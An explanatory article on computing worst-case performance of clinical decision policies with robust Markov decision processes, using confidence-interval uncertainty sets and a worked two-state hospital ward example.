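# Worst-case performance of clinical decision policies: robust Markov decision processes built from confidence intervals

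## Clinical decisions as models with estimated probabilities

A clinical decision policy is a rule for what to do with a patient in a given condition, such as when to start a drug or accept a donor organ. Researchers often design such rules with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which a patient moves between health states with probabilities that depend on the current state and the chosen action. They estimate the probabilities from patient records, compute the rule with the best expected result, and report both.

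Probabilities estimated from finite records contain some error. A hospital therefore needs to know how badly a policy that is optimal under the estimates could perform if the true probabilities lie elsewhere in the range consistent with the records. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, observed that analysts often computed the optimal policy as though the estimates were the true probabilities, and warned that this can seriously degrade performance. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, also warn in a study of blood pressure treatment that a policy that is optimal under an estimated model may still do poorly with real patients.

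### The parts of the model

Steimle and Denton's *Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases* describes a model of liver transplantation for a patient with end-stage liver disease and a willing living donor. The state is the patient's MELD score, which measures severity using laboratory results. The two actions available each day are to transplant or to wait. The reward for waiting is one day of life, after which the patient moves to another score or dies. The reward for transplanting is the expected number of days of life after surgery, which depends on the patient's condition and the quality of the match. Transplanting ends the process by moving the patient to an absorbing state, which no patient leaves. Researchers call a choice between acting now and waiting a stopping problem.

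"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the patient got there. Medical history matters, so the modeller has to include the relevant part of it in the state, such as a previous heart attack or the drugs a patient already takes. Including more history divides patients into finer states. Steimle and Denton point out that finer states leave fewer observed moves for each state and action, which increases the sampling error in each probability.

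Let s be a state, a an action and s′ the state one period later. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that a patient in s who receives a will be in s′ next period. For each s and a, these probabilities form a row that sums to 1. The modeller assigns each move a reward r(s, a, s′), such as a day of life. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every period of delay. With yearly periods and γ = 0.97, a healthy year ten years from now counts for about 0.74 of a healthy year today.

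A policy π assigns an action π(s) to each state. One could also allow policies that depend on the whole history or that pick a treatment by lot, but Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, remarks that it is hard to explain to practitioners why a random number generator should take part in the choice of a treatment. The value v(s) of a policy is the expected total discounted reward of a patient who starts in s. It satisfies one equation per state:

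v(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × ( r(s, π(s), s′) + γ v(s′) ), with the sum over all next states s′.

In words, the value of being in a state is the expected reward of the next period plus the discounted value of wherever the patient ends up. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, replace the fixed action π(s) by the best available action:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ).

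This is the Bellman equation, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. A policy that takes a maximizing action in every state is then optimal from every starting state. So if the probabilities are exact, one fixed action per state is enough.

### A ward with two levels of severity

A hypothetical ward sorts its patients into two states, High and Low severity. For a patient in High, staff can either wait and watch or operate early. The ward has records of 200 patient-periods (one patient followed for one period) of waiting in High. The patient moved to Low in 60 of them, stayed in High in 120 and had an emergency in 20, so the point estimates of the three probabilities are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. Each period, 50% of patients in Low go home alive, 48% stay in Low and 2% move to High.

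Let value be the chance of survival. A discharge counts 1 and an emergency counts 0.5, because half of the patients who have one survive it. There is no discounting (γ = 1), since a life saved next week is worth as much as one saved today. Without discounting the Bellman equation can fail to have a unique solution, but here every patient leaves the ward sooner or later with probability 1, which is enough to rule that out. If the staff always wait, the two equations are

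v(Low) = 0.50 × 1 + 0.48 v(Low) + 0.02 v(High)

v(High) = 0.30 v(Low) + 0.60 v(High) + 0.10 × 0.5

The second equation simplifies to v(High) = 0.75 v(Low) + 0.125. Substituting this into the first gives v(Low) ≈ 0.995 and v(High) ≈ 0.871. Of the 80 recorded exits from High, 60 went to Low and 20 were emergencies. So three in four waiting patients reach Low, where survival is nearly certain, and the fourth has an even chance of surviving.

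The example takes as known that an early operation in High is worth 0.85. Waiting is worth 0.021 more, or about two extra survivors per hundred patients. The model that uses the point estimates is called the nominal model, and its optimal policy is to wait.

### Why the policy that looks best tends to disappoint

The reliability of that 0.021 margin depends on two sources of variation, which Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) distinguish in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*. Internal variance is due to chance, since one patient may survive and another die even when their probabilities are the same. It averages out over many patients. Parametric variance comes from errors in the estimated probabilities. Treating more patients does not reduce it, because every decision relies on the same mistaken estimates. For a hospital policy, parametric variance is usually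 the bigger concern.

Value is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities, so overestimating a probability can change the value by a different amount than underestimating it equally. In matrix form, the values of a fixed policy are v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r, where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, r lists the expected one-period rewards and I is the identity matrix. The formula contains an inverse because a patient can pass through the same state many times, and the same misjudged probability applies each time. In the ward, if the chance of staying in High is 0.70 instead of 0.60, with the chance of moving to Low changed to compensate, waiting is worth 0.829, a loss of 0.042. If the chance of staying is 0.50, waiting is worth 0.897, a gain of only 0.026. Even when the estimated probabilities are right on average, the values computed from them can therefore be wrong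 on average. Mannor and colleagues add that a given error can have a particularly large effect when the discount factor is close to 1, as it tends to be in models of long-term survival.

Choosing the policy with the best estimate adds a separate bias, which is always upward. Suppose waiting were truly worth 0.85, the same as operating. Estimates for waiting from different samples of 200 patient-periods would scatter around 0.85 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.025. The analyst would recommend waiting and report its estimate when that estimate was above 0.85, and would otherwise recommend the operation and report 0.85. The reported value would average about 0.86, although neither policy achieves more than 0.85, because the analyst discards waiting whenever its estimate is too low.

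*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the general phenomenon its name. In its example, reproduced in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero and independent estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85 (the match with the operation's value is a coincidence). The overestimate grows with the number of options, and an MDP with 64 states and two actions has 2⁶⁴ policies that assign one action to each state.

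Mannor and colleagues made the most careful measurement of these effects in real data, using the records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order catalog firm. Their model had 64 states and a repeated choice between mailing and not mailing. They split about 164 million observations into 250 subsamples, estimated the model separately in each, and compared the results with those from the full data, which they treated as the truth. For the firm's existing policy, the estimates had negligible bias, averaging $28.65 per customer against a true value of $28.54. But even with some 657,000 observations per subsample, 95% of the estimates fell between $26.59 and $30.49, a range of about 14% of the true value.

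When they optimized, however, the policies they derived from about 1.6 million observations looked better on those observations than on the rest of the data, by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum. They propose choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. This removes the optimistic bias from the reported figure, but the policy is still optimized for slightly wrong probabilities.

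The percentages for catalog customers will not carry over to patients, but clinical data sets are usually far smaller, so there is little reason to expect smaller errors. In an earlier simulation, described in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) sampled each state of a ten-state model 200 times, the same number as for High in the ward. The true value was 1.78, and over 1,000 repetitions the estimates ranged from roughly 1 to 2.8. It would also be hard to set aside half of a ward's 200 patient-periods for validation. Even a better central estimate would not show how low the result could go.

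### Nominal and worst-case performance

That calls for a different calculation. Write R(π, P) for the value of policy π when the transition probabilities are P, and P̂ for the point estimates. The nominal performance of the policy is R(π, P̂), its value in the nominal model. Now let U be an uncertainty set, the collection of transition probabilities that the analyst treats as compatible with the data. The worst-case performance of the policy is the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U. The worst-case deterioration is the gap between the two:

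deterioration = R(π, P̂) − min over P in U of R(π, P).

The worst case is still an expected value. It is the average result over many patients if the probabilities are the least favorable to the policy that the set permits, not the result for the unluckiest patient.

For the ward, the number of stays in High is fixed at 120, and only the split of the other 80 patient-periods between emergencies and moves to Low varies.

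| Emergencies per 200 | Moves to Low per 200 | Value of waiting in High |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 0.935 |
| 20 (as recorded) | 60 | 0.871 |
| 24 | 56 | 0.846 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.808 |

If the analyst allows for any number of emergencies from 10 to 30, waiting has a nominal performance of 0.871 and a worst-case performance of 0.808. The worst-case deterioration is therefore 0.063, three times the margin by which waiting beat operating early. An increase from 20 to 24 emergencies is already enough to make operating early the better choice.

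However, the range from 10 to 30 was arbitrary, and the answer depends entirely on it. A worst case is meaningful only if the uncertainty set has a statistical justification, such as confidence intervals around the estimated probabilities.

### How the method developed

Researchers began using MDPs in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. Silver (1963) soon studied MDPs with uncertain probabilities in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem partly as a game and gave algorithms for finding the policy with the best worst case and the policy with the best best case. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described each row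 of probabilities by linear inequalities, which they thought well suited to confidence limits. Givan, Leach and Dean (2000), in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, put lower and upper bounds on every probability and reward, and showed how to compute the tightest range that contains a fixed policy's value in every model within the bounds. Iyengar objected that Satia and Lave and White and Eldeib did not discuss how to construct the set of probabilities, and that their methods took at least ten times as much computation as an ordinary MDP. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, addressed both problems. They derived uncertainty sets from statistical confidence or likelihood regions and found the best worst-case policy with little more computation than an ordinary MDP needs, provided that the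 error in one state does not restrict the errors in others. They did not settle which set to use. In a short early version, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui argued that separate intervals for each probability may represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies, which is nearly the opposite of White and Eldeib's view. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, used the observation history to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a probability fixed in advance.

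## From patient records to confidence intervals

To turn patient records into an uncertainty set, an analyst first divides each patient's stay into periods and notes, for each period, the patient's state s, the action a and the state s′ one period later. Let m(s, a) be the number of patient-periods with state s and action a, and n(s, a, s′) the number of those that ended in s′. The point estimate of the transition probability is n(s, a, s′) / m(s, a). Of the m = 200 patient-periods of waiting in High, 60 ended in Low, 120 in High and 20 in an emergency.

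If the m patient-periods behind a row are independent draws from the same probabilities, the row's counts follow a multinomial distribution, like the results of repeated throws of a loaded die. Each count on its own is binomial, and the probability estimated from it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true probability. The counts depend on one another because they add up to m, so a sample with too many emergencies has too few of some other outcome. Treating five periods from one patient as five independent draws is right only if the state captures everything about the patient that affects the next transition.

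### Intervals for the ward

The simplest interval uses the normal approximation and is the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. For a single probability at 95% confidence, the multiplier is 1.96. The High row needs three intervals, and the analyst wants 95% confidence that all three contain the true probabilities. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so each interval can be allowed a 5%/3, or about 1.7%, chance of missing. This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the multiplier to 2.394.

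For emergencies the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90/200) = 0.0212, which gives 0.10 ± 0.051. The same calculation for all three moves gives:

- Low: 0.222 to 0.378
- High: 0.517 to 0.683
- emergency: 0.049 to 0.151

The uncertainty set for the row consists of every triple of probabilities that falls within these limits and sums to 1. The interval for emergencies is equivalent to 9.8 to 30.2 emergencies per 200 patient-periods, so the arbitrary range of 10 to 30 was about right. But the number of patients who stay in High can now also vary.

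### Why the worst case is a lower bound

The analyst uses the records to compute an uncertainty set U for the true transition probabilities P*. If the method of computing U gives a set that contains P* with at least 95% probability, then with at least that probability, the worst-case performance of every policy over U is no higher than its true performance.

The proof is short. Suppose P* lies in U. Then R(π, P*) is one of the values over which the worst case takes its minimum, and a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it ranges over, so

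min over P in U of R(π, P) ≤ R(π, P*).

This holds for every policy π at once whenever P* lies in U, which happens with probability at least 95%.

The inequality holds for all policies simultaneously, so it also holds for a policy that the analyst picked after looking at the same data. The optimizer's curse inflates the chosen policy's nominal value but does not invalidate the bound. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use this in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. They choose the policy with the best worst case over a confidence region and guarantee, at the region's confidence level, that it performs at least as well as that worst case. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) use the same step in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* to extend the joint coverage of their transition intervals to bounds on what would have happened under other actions.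 Their test cases include a simulated sepsis model.

The 95% describes how often the procedure works. If many hospitals with the same true probabilities each collected records and computed a set, about 95% or more would obtain valid bounds. The guarantee is "at least" 95% because a bound can hold even when U misses P*, for instance when the error makes the policy look worse than it is. The guarantee covers only sampling error, not confounded treatment choices or later changes in practice.

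The proof relies on simultaneous coverage, the probability that all the intervals contain their true values at once. If a model has ten independent rows, each with a 95% confidence region, the chance that all ten regions contain their true values is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. These regions therefore don't justify reporting the resulting worst case as a 95% bound.

The remedy is to use a higher confidence level for each row. For ten rows and 95% confidence overall, the Bonferroni correction sets it at 99.5%. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that if the rows are independent, we can multiply their coverage probabilities, so each row needs only 0.95^(1/10), or 99.49%. The difference is negligible here, and Bonferroni doesn't require independence. They also reduce the number of intervals. A row with two possible outcomes needs only one, since the second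 probability is 1 minus the first, and a certain transition needs none.

Simultaneous coverage widens the intervals only moderately. With ten rows of three outcomes each, the multiplier rises from 2.39 to 3.14, and with 1,000 intervals it is only about 4.06.

### Other ways of bounding a row

The normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, does not guarantee the coverage that the proof requires. Meggendorfer and colleagues list it among the methods that can fall short of their stated confidence in small samples. The alternatives differ in their assumptions and in how wide their intervals are.

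Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the observations are independent and bounded. If α′ is the error allowed per interval, the half-width is √(ln(2/α′)/(2m)), which is 0.109 for every probability in the High row. A rare outcome has a smaller standard error than a common one, but the formula does not account for this, so the interval is especially loose for emergencies.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit for emergencies is the probability at which 20 or fewer in 200 would occur with chance α′/2, and its lower limit is the probability at which 20 or more would occur with that same chance. The interval has at least the stated coverage for every sample size and every true probability. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the same binomial tails, so for the same α′ the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's.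 The Clopper–Pearson interval is still somewhat conservative, because counts are whole numbers, which usually makes the actual coverage higher than stated.

Goodman's 1965 method keeps the Bonferroni multiplier but calculates the standard error at each candidate probability rather than at the estimate, which gives a Wilson score interval for each outcome. These intervals are narrow, but they rely on a large-sample approximation. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) prefers Clopper–Pearson because the approximation can leave Wilson intervals short of their stated coverage near 0 and 1. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that a continuity correction repairs the coverage. They find the corrected intervals narrower than Clopper–Pearson for probabilities near one half but wider near 0 and 1, where rare harms in clinical models fall.

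Sison and Glaz's 1995 method replaces Bonferroni with an approximation to the joint distribution of all the counts. It gives every outcome in the row an interval of the same length, here roughly 0.07 on either side. This is narrower than the Bonferroni interval for the common outcome of staying in High, but not for emergencies.

Another approach limits the L1 distance between the true and estimated rows, which is the sum of |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| over all next states. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a radius that reduces to √((2/m) ln(2^S/δ)) for a single row with S possible next states and a total error δ. For the High row this is 0.225. Raising one probability means lowering others by the same total, so no single probability can move by more than half the radius, or 0.113. The bound assumes as little as Hoeffding's, but its radius grows with the number of states.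 With 100 possible next states and the same 200 observations, the radius would be 0.85, and the largest possible distance is 2.

A likelihood region contains every row under which the observed counts are not too improbable. *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann's lecture slides on joint work with Kuhn and Rustem, defines the region as all transition probabilities whose log-likelihood is within a fixed distance of the maximum. Standard likelihood-ratio theory sets that distance at half a chi-square quantile. The High row has two free probabilities, so the distance is 5.99/2, or about 3.0. Within one row, the drop in log-likelihood equals m times the relative entropy Σ p̂(s′) ln(p̂(s′)/p(s′)), so a likelihood region is also a relative-entropy region.

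The table applies each method to the High row, with 95% confidence for the row as a whole. The last two lines show the range each probability can take on its own.

| Method | Low | High | Emergency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation, Bonferroni | 0.222–0.378 | 0.517–0.683 | 0.049–0.151 | Large samples |
| Goodman | 0.229–0.382 | 0.515–0.679 | 0.060–0.162 | Large samples |
| Sison–Glaz (rounded) | 0.23–0.37 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.03–0.17 | Large samples |
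| Clopper–Pearson, Bonferroni | 0.225–0.384 | 0.513–0.683 | 0.056–0.162 | Any sample size |
| Hoeffding, Bonferroni | 0.191–0.409 | 0.491–0.709 | 0–0.209 | Any sample size |
| L1 bound | 0.187–0.413 | 0.487–0.713 | 0–0.213 | Any sample size |
| Likelihood region | 0.225–0.383 | 0.514–0.682 | 0.056–0.160 | Large samples |

The likelihood region excludes combinations of probabilities that separate intervals allow, although it looks no smaller than the Clopper–Pearson intervals. One example is the row with 0.222 for Low, 0.627 for High and 0.151 for emergency. Each entry is within its normal-approximation limits, but the row's log-likelihood is 4.5 below the maximum, well outside the region. Separate intervals let two unfavorable errors reach their extremes together, which the data make much less likely than either one alone. This is the basis of Nilim and El Ghaoui's objection to separate intervals.

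The smaller region has two drawbacks. First, Wiesemann establishes its coverage only in the limit of long histories, and only if the policy that generated the records keeps visiting every state and action. The method of types, a classical bound that holds for any sample size, would raise the permitted drop in the High row from 3.0 to 12.9. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018) improve on that bound for all sample sizes and numbers of outcomes in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*. Second, the region can make computation harder. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton concede that elliptical sets represent the confidence region well, but they choose intervals because curved sets lead to nonlinear problems that can be hard to solve in practice.

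For a clinical model with modest counts, Clopper–Pearson with Bonferroni seems the most defensible default. In the ward, it raises the upper limit for emergencies only from 0.151 to 0.162, and its guarantee does not require a large sample.

### Rare transitions, zero counts and sparse states

The choice of method matters more when events are rare. If the ward had recorded 2 emergencies instead of 20 in 200 patient-periods, the normal approximation would give an interval from −0.007 to 0.027, while Clopper–Pearson would give one from 0.0007 to 0.042. The approximation puts the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety, far too low.

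When no emergencies are recorded, the normal approximation fails because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 1 − (α′/2)^(1/m), which is 0.024 here, so 200 patient-periods without an emergency are compatible with a risk of more than 2% per period.

Whether to allow for unseen transitions is a modeling decision with large consequences. Zhang and colleagues fix a transition's probability at zero when its estimate is zero. Petrik and Russell do the same in a variant of the Hoeffding set, to make it less conservative. Excluding unseen transitions is reasonable when they are medically impossible, such as a return from death, but it also removes a rare complication from the worst case if the sample was too small to contain one. Data alone cannot show which unseen transitions are possible. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and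 colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a coin that has so far shown only tails. If heads is possible, it will eventually appear with probability 1, but a finite run of tails cannot show whether it is possible. Clinicians therefore have to specify which transitions are possible.

Some rows have hardly any data. If staff never operated on patients in a certain state, the corresponding row has no observations, so its intervals run from 0 to 1 and the worst case becomes uninformative. Analysts often pool similar states to address this. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) formalizes a version of this approach, using specified analogies between state-action pairs to tighten the intervals of pairs with few or no observations.

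Pooling reduces sampling error but introduces a bias that the interval does not account for. For example, if two neighboring severity levels have true emergency risks of 0.05 and 0.15 and equal numbers of patients, the pooled estimate will be close to 0.10. With 100 patient-periods in total, the interval is about 0.028 to 0.172 and still contains both true values. With 800, it is 0.075 to 0.125 and contains neither. An analyst who can bound the difference in risk between the two levels should widen the pooled interval by that bound.

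### How the intervals shrink with more data

Apart from such bias, more records help, but slowly, because the interval's width is proportional to 1/√m. Halving it takes four times as many patient-periods. In the ward, waiting stopped being the better choice when the probability of an emergency rose from 10% to 12% and the probability of moving to Low fell by the same amount. If the estimate stayed at 10%, the hospital would need about 1,300 patient-periods in High, rather than 200, to bring the upper limit below 12%.

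Each interval is estimated from the patient-periods observed in one state under one action. Even a data set of millions of records can contain only a few dozen observations of each of the most severe states, so the intervals for those states will be wide.

The analyst should also fix the sample size before looking at the results. Suppose a hospital recomputes its intervals every month and stops as soon as the worst case looks good enough. Each month's set may have 95% coverage, but the set the hospital stops on does not, because the stopping rule selects for errors that make the worst case look better. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most of the earlier work they reviewed on verifying MDPs from repeated sampling. They replace the usual intervals with confidence sequences, which are valid at all sample sizes at once. A hospital that plans only a few analyses could instead divide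 the 5% error probability among them.

### Covering more than the value requires

Simultaneous coverage of all the probabilities is sufficient but not necessary for a valid lower bound. The value of waiting in High depends on its row of probabilities only through the weighted average 0.30 v(Low) + 0.60 v(High) + 0.10 × 0.5. An error that lowers one probability and raises another can leave this average almost unchanged, but the intervals must still be wide enough to allow for it.

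With v(Low) and v(High) held at their nominal values, the weighted average in the ward is 0.871. The lowest average that the three intervals permit is 0.843, while a one-sided 95% limit for the average itself, based on its standard error of 0.0096, is 0.856. Even in the ward, then, covering all three probabilities nearly doubles the allowance for error, from 0.016 to 0.028.

Petrik and Russell point out that, in general, a policy's worst case is a valid bound as long as, in each state, the worst row in the set gives an average no higher than the true row does, with the next states valued at their worst-case values. A confidence region ensures this for every possible assignment of values to states, which is far more than is needed to bound one policy. In a simulation with one transition to five possible states, they asked for 95% confidence, so a correctly sized set should have failed about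 5% of the time. Their confidence regions never failed, while smaller Bayesian sets fitted to the value itself failed at the intended 5%.

An analyst who knows in advance how the states rank in value from best to worst, as is often plausible for a severity score, can use a smaller L1 radius. Petrik and Russell show that S can then replace the term 2^S in the radius. For 100 next states and 200 observations, this reduces the radius from 0.85 to 0.28.

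But smaller sets give up some of the protection. A limit for one weighted average is valid for values the analyst fixed beforehand, and those values change with the policy. If the analyst compares many policies and reports the one with the best limit, the optimizer's curse returns. A full confidence region is wider because it covers all those comparisons in advance.

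## Computing the worst case of a fixed policy

Checking every extreme table of probabilities in the uncertainty set to find a policy's worst case is practical only for tiny models. A row with three possible outcomes and an interval for each can have up to six corners, so a model with 20 such rows can have 6²⁰ combinations of corners, more than 10¹⁵. A much faster method exists if the errors in different rows are independent.

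### A game against nature

Researchers describe the search as a game. The hospital commits to a policy π, and then an imaginary opponent called nature picks probabilities from the uncertainty set U to minimize the policy's value.

In a rectangular set, each state s has its own set U(s) of permitted rows for the action π(s), and nature can choose a row in one state without restricting its choice in another. Intervals computed row by row give a set of this kind. Because nature can choose rows as freely as the staff can choose treatments, it faces an MDP of its own, which Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls the adversarial MDP. This MDP has the same states, the actions available in s are the rows in U(s), and nature's reward is the negative of the patient's.

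Let v⁻(s) be the worst-case value of the policy for a patient who starts in s. It satisfies the robust Bellman recursion:

v⁻(s) = min over p in U(s) of Σ p(s′) × ( r(s, π(s), s′) + γ v⁻(s′) ), with the sum over all next states s′.

In words, nature picks the row with the lowest average, counting each next state at its own worst-case value.

This gives the true minimum. For any table P in U, the policy's values satisfy the same equation with P's rows in place of the minimum. Replacing those rows with the minimizing ones can only lower the right-hand side, and repeating this brings the values down to v⁻, so no table in U gives a value below v⁻ in any state. Because U is rectangular, it also contains the table made up of every state's minimizing rows. The policy's value under that table is exactly v⁻, so the same table is the worst for every starting state.

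The analyst can solve the recursion by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. The probabilities in a row sum to 1, so the two discounted averages for that row differ by at most γd, and so do the smallest discounted averages. If one of the guesses is the exact solution, this means that each round multiplies the other's largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.97, it takes 227 rounds to guarantee a thousandfold reduction in the error.

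Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds. The analyst fixes one row of transition probabilities for each state, solves the linear equations for the resulting values, and finds the worst row for each state given those values. The analyst then repeats the last two steps with the new rows until no row changes.

The ward has no discounting, so this argument does not apply to it directly. The recursion still converges because patients leave. Even under the transition probabilities within the intervals that keep patients on the ward longest, at most 78% of those in High remain on the ward two periods later, so every two rounds cut the error by at least 22%.

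### Finding the worst row from intervals

Each round needs the worst row in every state. When the set consists of intervals, a short procedure finds it:

1. Set every probability to its lower limit.
2. Rank the next states from worst to best by r(s, π(s), s′) + γ v⁻(s′), using the current guess for v⁻.
3. Give the remaining probability to the worst outcome until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until the row sums to 1.

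If an outcome's probability is above its lower limit and a worse outcome's probability is below its upper limit, moving a little probability from the better outcome to the worse one lowers the average. The procedure works because the finished row allows no such move. *Data Uncertainty in Markov Chains*, a working paper that Goh, Bayati and colleagues later published in revised form, notes that a single sort of the values serves all the rows when rewards depend only on the current state.

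In the ward, only the High row is uncertain. The lower limits on its probabilities are 0.222 for Low, 0.517 for High and 0.049 for an emergency. They sum to 0.788, which leaves a probability of 0.212 to distribute. An emergency is the worst outcome, so we add 0.102 to it, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.151. Staying in High is the next worst, so we add the remaining 0.110 there, which brings it to 0.627, and Low stays at 0.222.

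With the next states at their nominal values, this row has the average of 0.843 given earlier. But that figure still counts a patient who stays in High at 0.871, as if the bad luck lasted only one period. The next round counts that patient at 0.843 and gives 0.825, and further rounds settle at 0.793. Policy iteration needs only one change of row, because the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. The equation for Low is unchanged, and the one for High becomes

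v(High) = 0.222 v(Low) + 0.627 v(High) + 0.151 × 0.5

Together they give v(Low) ≈ 0.992 and v(High) ≈ 0.793.

The value of waiting therefore falls from 0.871 to 0.793 in the worst case. This drop of 0.078 is almost four times the margin by which waiting beat operating early. Filling the best outcomes first instead gives the row 0.378, 0.573 and 0.049 and the best-case value of 0.941.

Nature keeps more patients in High, even though a longer stay does no harm by itself in a model without discounting. Every patient eventually leaves High, so the value depends on how the exits divide between emergencies and moves to Low. In the worst case, emergencies make up 40% of the exits rather than 25%, partly because nature lowers the probability of moving to Low. Since the probability of an emergency is already at its upper limit, the probability taken from Low can only go to staying in High.

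Other uncertainty sets need a different third step. For an L1 bound, the worst row is found by moving probability equal to half the radius from the best outcomes to the worst one. For a likelihood region, each p(s′) in the worst row is proportional to p̂(s′)/(x(s′) + ν), where x(s′) is the value of the outcome. A one-dimensional search finds the number ν at which the log-likelihood drops by exactly the permitted amount. The table gives the worst rows for the 95% sets of the previous section.

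| Uncertainty set | Low | High | Emergency | Worst-case value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood region | 0.248 | 0.600 | 0.152 | 0.806 |
| Normal approximation, Bonferroni | 0.222 | 0.627 | 0.151 | 0.793 |
| Clopper–Pearson, Bonferroni | 0.225 | 0.613 | 0.162 | 0.786 |
| Hoeffding, Bonferroni | 0.191 | 0.600 | 0.209 | 0.734 |
| L1 bound | 0.187 | 0.600 | 0.213 | 0.729 |

The same 200 patient-periods thus give a deterioration of between 0.065 and 0.142, depending on the uncertainty set. Using separate intervals instead of the likelihood region adds 0.013, and the exact coverage of Clopper–Pearson adds another 0.007. The Hoeffding and L1 sets are so loose that an analyst who uses them may reject a sound policy.

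### Fixed or changing probabilities

The recursion allows the worst-case row of transition probabilities to change each time a patient visits a state. The unknown probabilities of a disease are usually better treated as fixed, and the model of Goh and colleagues keeps the same worst-case rows throughout.

For a rectangular set, an infinite horizon and a policy with one action per state, the worst case is the same whether the transition probabilities stay fixed or can change over time. A fixed table of minimizing rows already attains the minimum, so allowing the probabilities to change cannot lower it.

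With a finite horizon, the worst case can depend on whether the transition probabilities may change from year to year, because the ranking of the next states may depend on how much time is left. Suppose a patient can enter either a slow decline, with quality weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in successive years, or a recovery from major surgery, with 0.5 in the first year and 0.9 in each later one. With one year left, the recovery is worse (0.5 against 0.8 QALYs). With four years left, the decline is worse (2.0 against 3.2). If the probabilities can change, the worst case makes decline more likely early on and recovery more likely at the end. If they can't, a single set of probabilities has to balance the two.

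Iskandar (2026), in *Imprecise Transition Matrices for Markov Cohort Models*, shows that the worst case with changing probabilities is never higher than the worst case with fixed probabilities, so the first is a lower bound on the second. The two are equal if the same row is worst in every period. This happens, for instance, when each row depends on a single number and the outcome always rises or always falls as that number increases.

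Iskandar's example meets this condition. The model compares closing a patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart, with drug treatment alone over seven years in patients who have had an unexplained stroke. Two pooled trials recorded no further strokes in about 1,429 patient-years after closure and 20 in about 1,414 patient-years on drugs alone. At the point estimates, closure is better by $167 per patient when a QALY is valued at $150,000. Over the permitted stroke probabilities, this advantage ranges from −$1,387 to $1,618, so either treatment could be preferable at that valuation.

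These limits understate the uncertainty. Iskandar builds the set by adding two hypothetical observations to each arm and allowing them to have any outcome, which puts the yearly stroke risk on drugs between 0.0141 and 0.0155. A 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 20 events would be roughly 0.009 to 0.022. With confidence intervals, the range of the difference would be several times wider.

### When errors in different rows are linked

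The convenient assumption that rows are independent is often false in medicine. Iskandar lists three things that link rows: a single parameter, such as a relative risk, may enter several of them; the analyst may require the whole table to reproduce an observed figure, such as overall survival; or a treatment-effect model may derive the rows under treatment from the rows without it. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, add that genetics, demographics and physiology may drive the transitions out of several health states at once, and warn that rectangular sets can then be very conservative.

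Suppose, for example, that half of a hospital's patients are at risk of a clot and half at risk of a bleed, and that both risks depend on an unknown clotting tendency x between 0 and 1. The first group survives with probability 0.9 − 0.2x and the second with probability 0.7 + 0.2x, so average survival is 0.80 for every x. A rectangular set allows x = 1 for the first group and x = 0 for the second, which gives a worst case of 0.70 even though x must be the same for both groups.

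The figure of 0.70 is still a valid lower bound, since a larger set can only lower the minimum. Goh and colleagues prove that the recursion never overstates the worst-case value, whatever the set. An analyst with linked rows can therefore run the recursion first and stop if the bound is good enough. If it isn't, the analyst has to treat the rows jointly, because the minimizing rows may not form a permitted table.

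### Why linked sets are hard in general

Computing the worst case is NP-hard for arbitrary linked sets. An efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Goh and colleagues prove this using one of these problems, the Hamiltonian cycle problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a traveler can visit each of N towns connected by one-way roads exactly once and return to the start.

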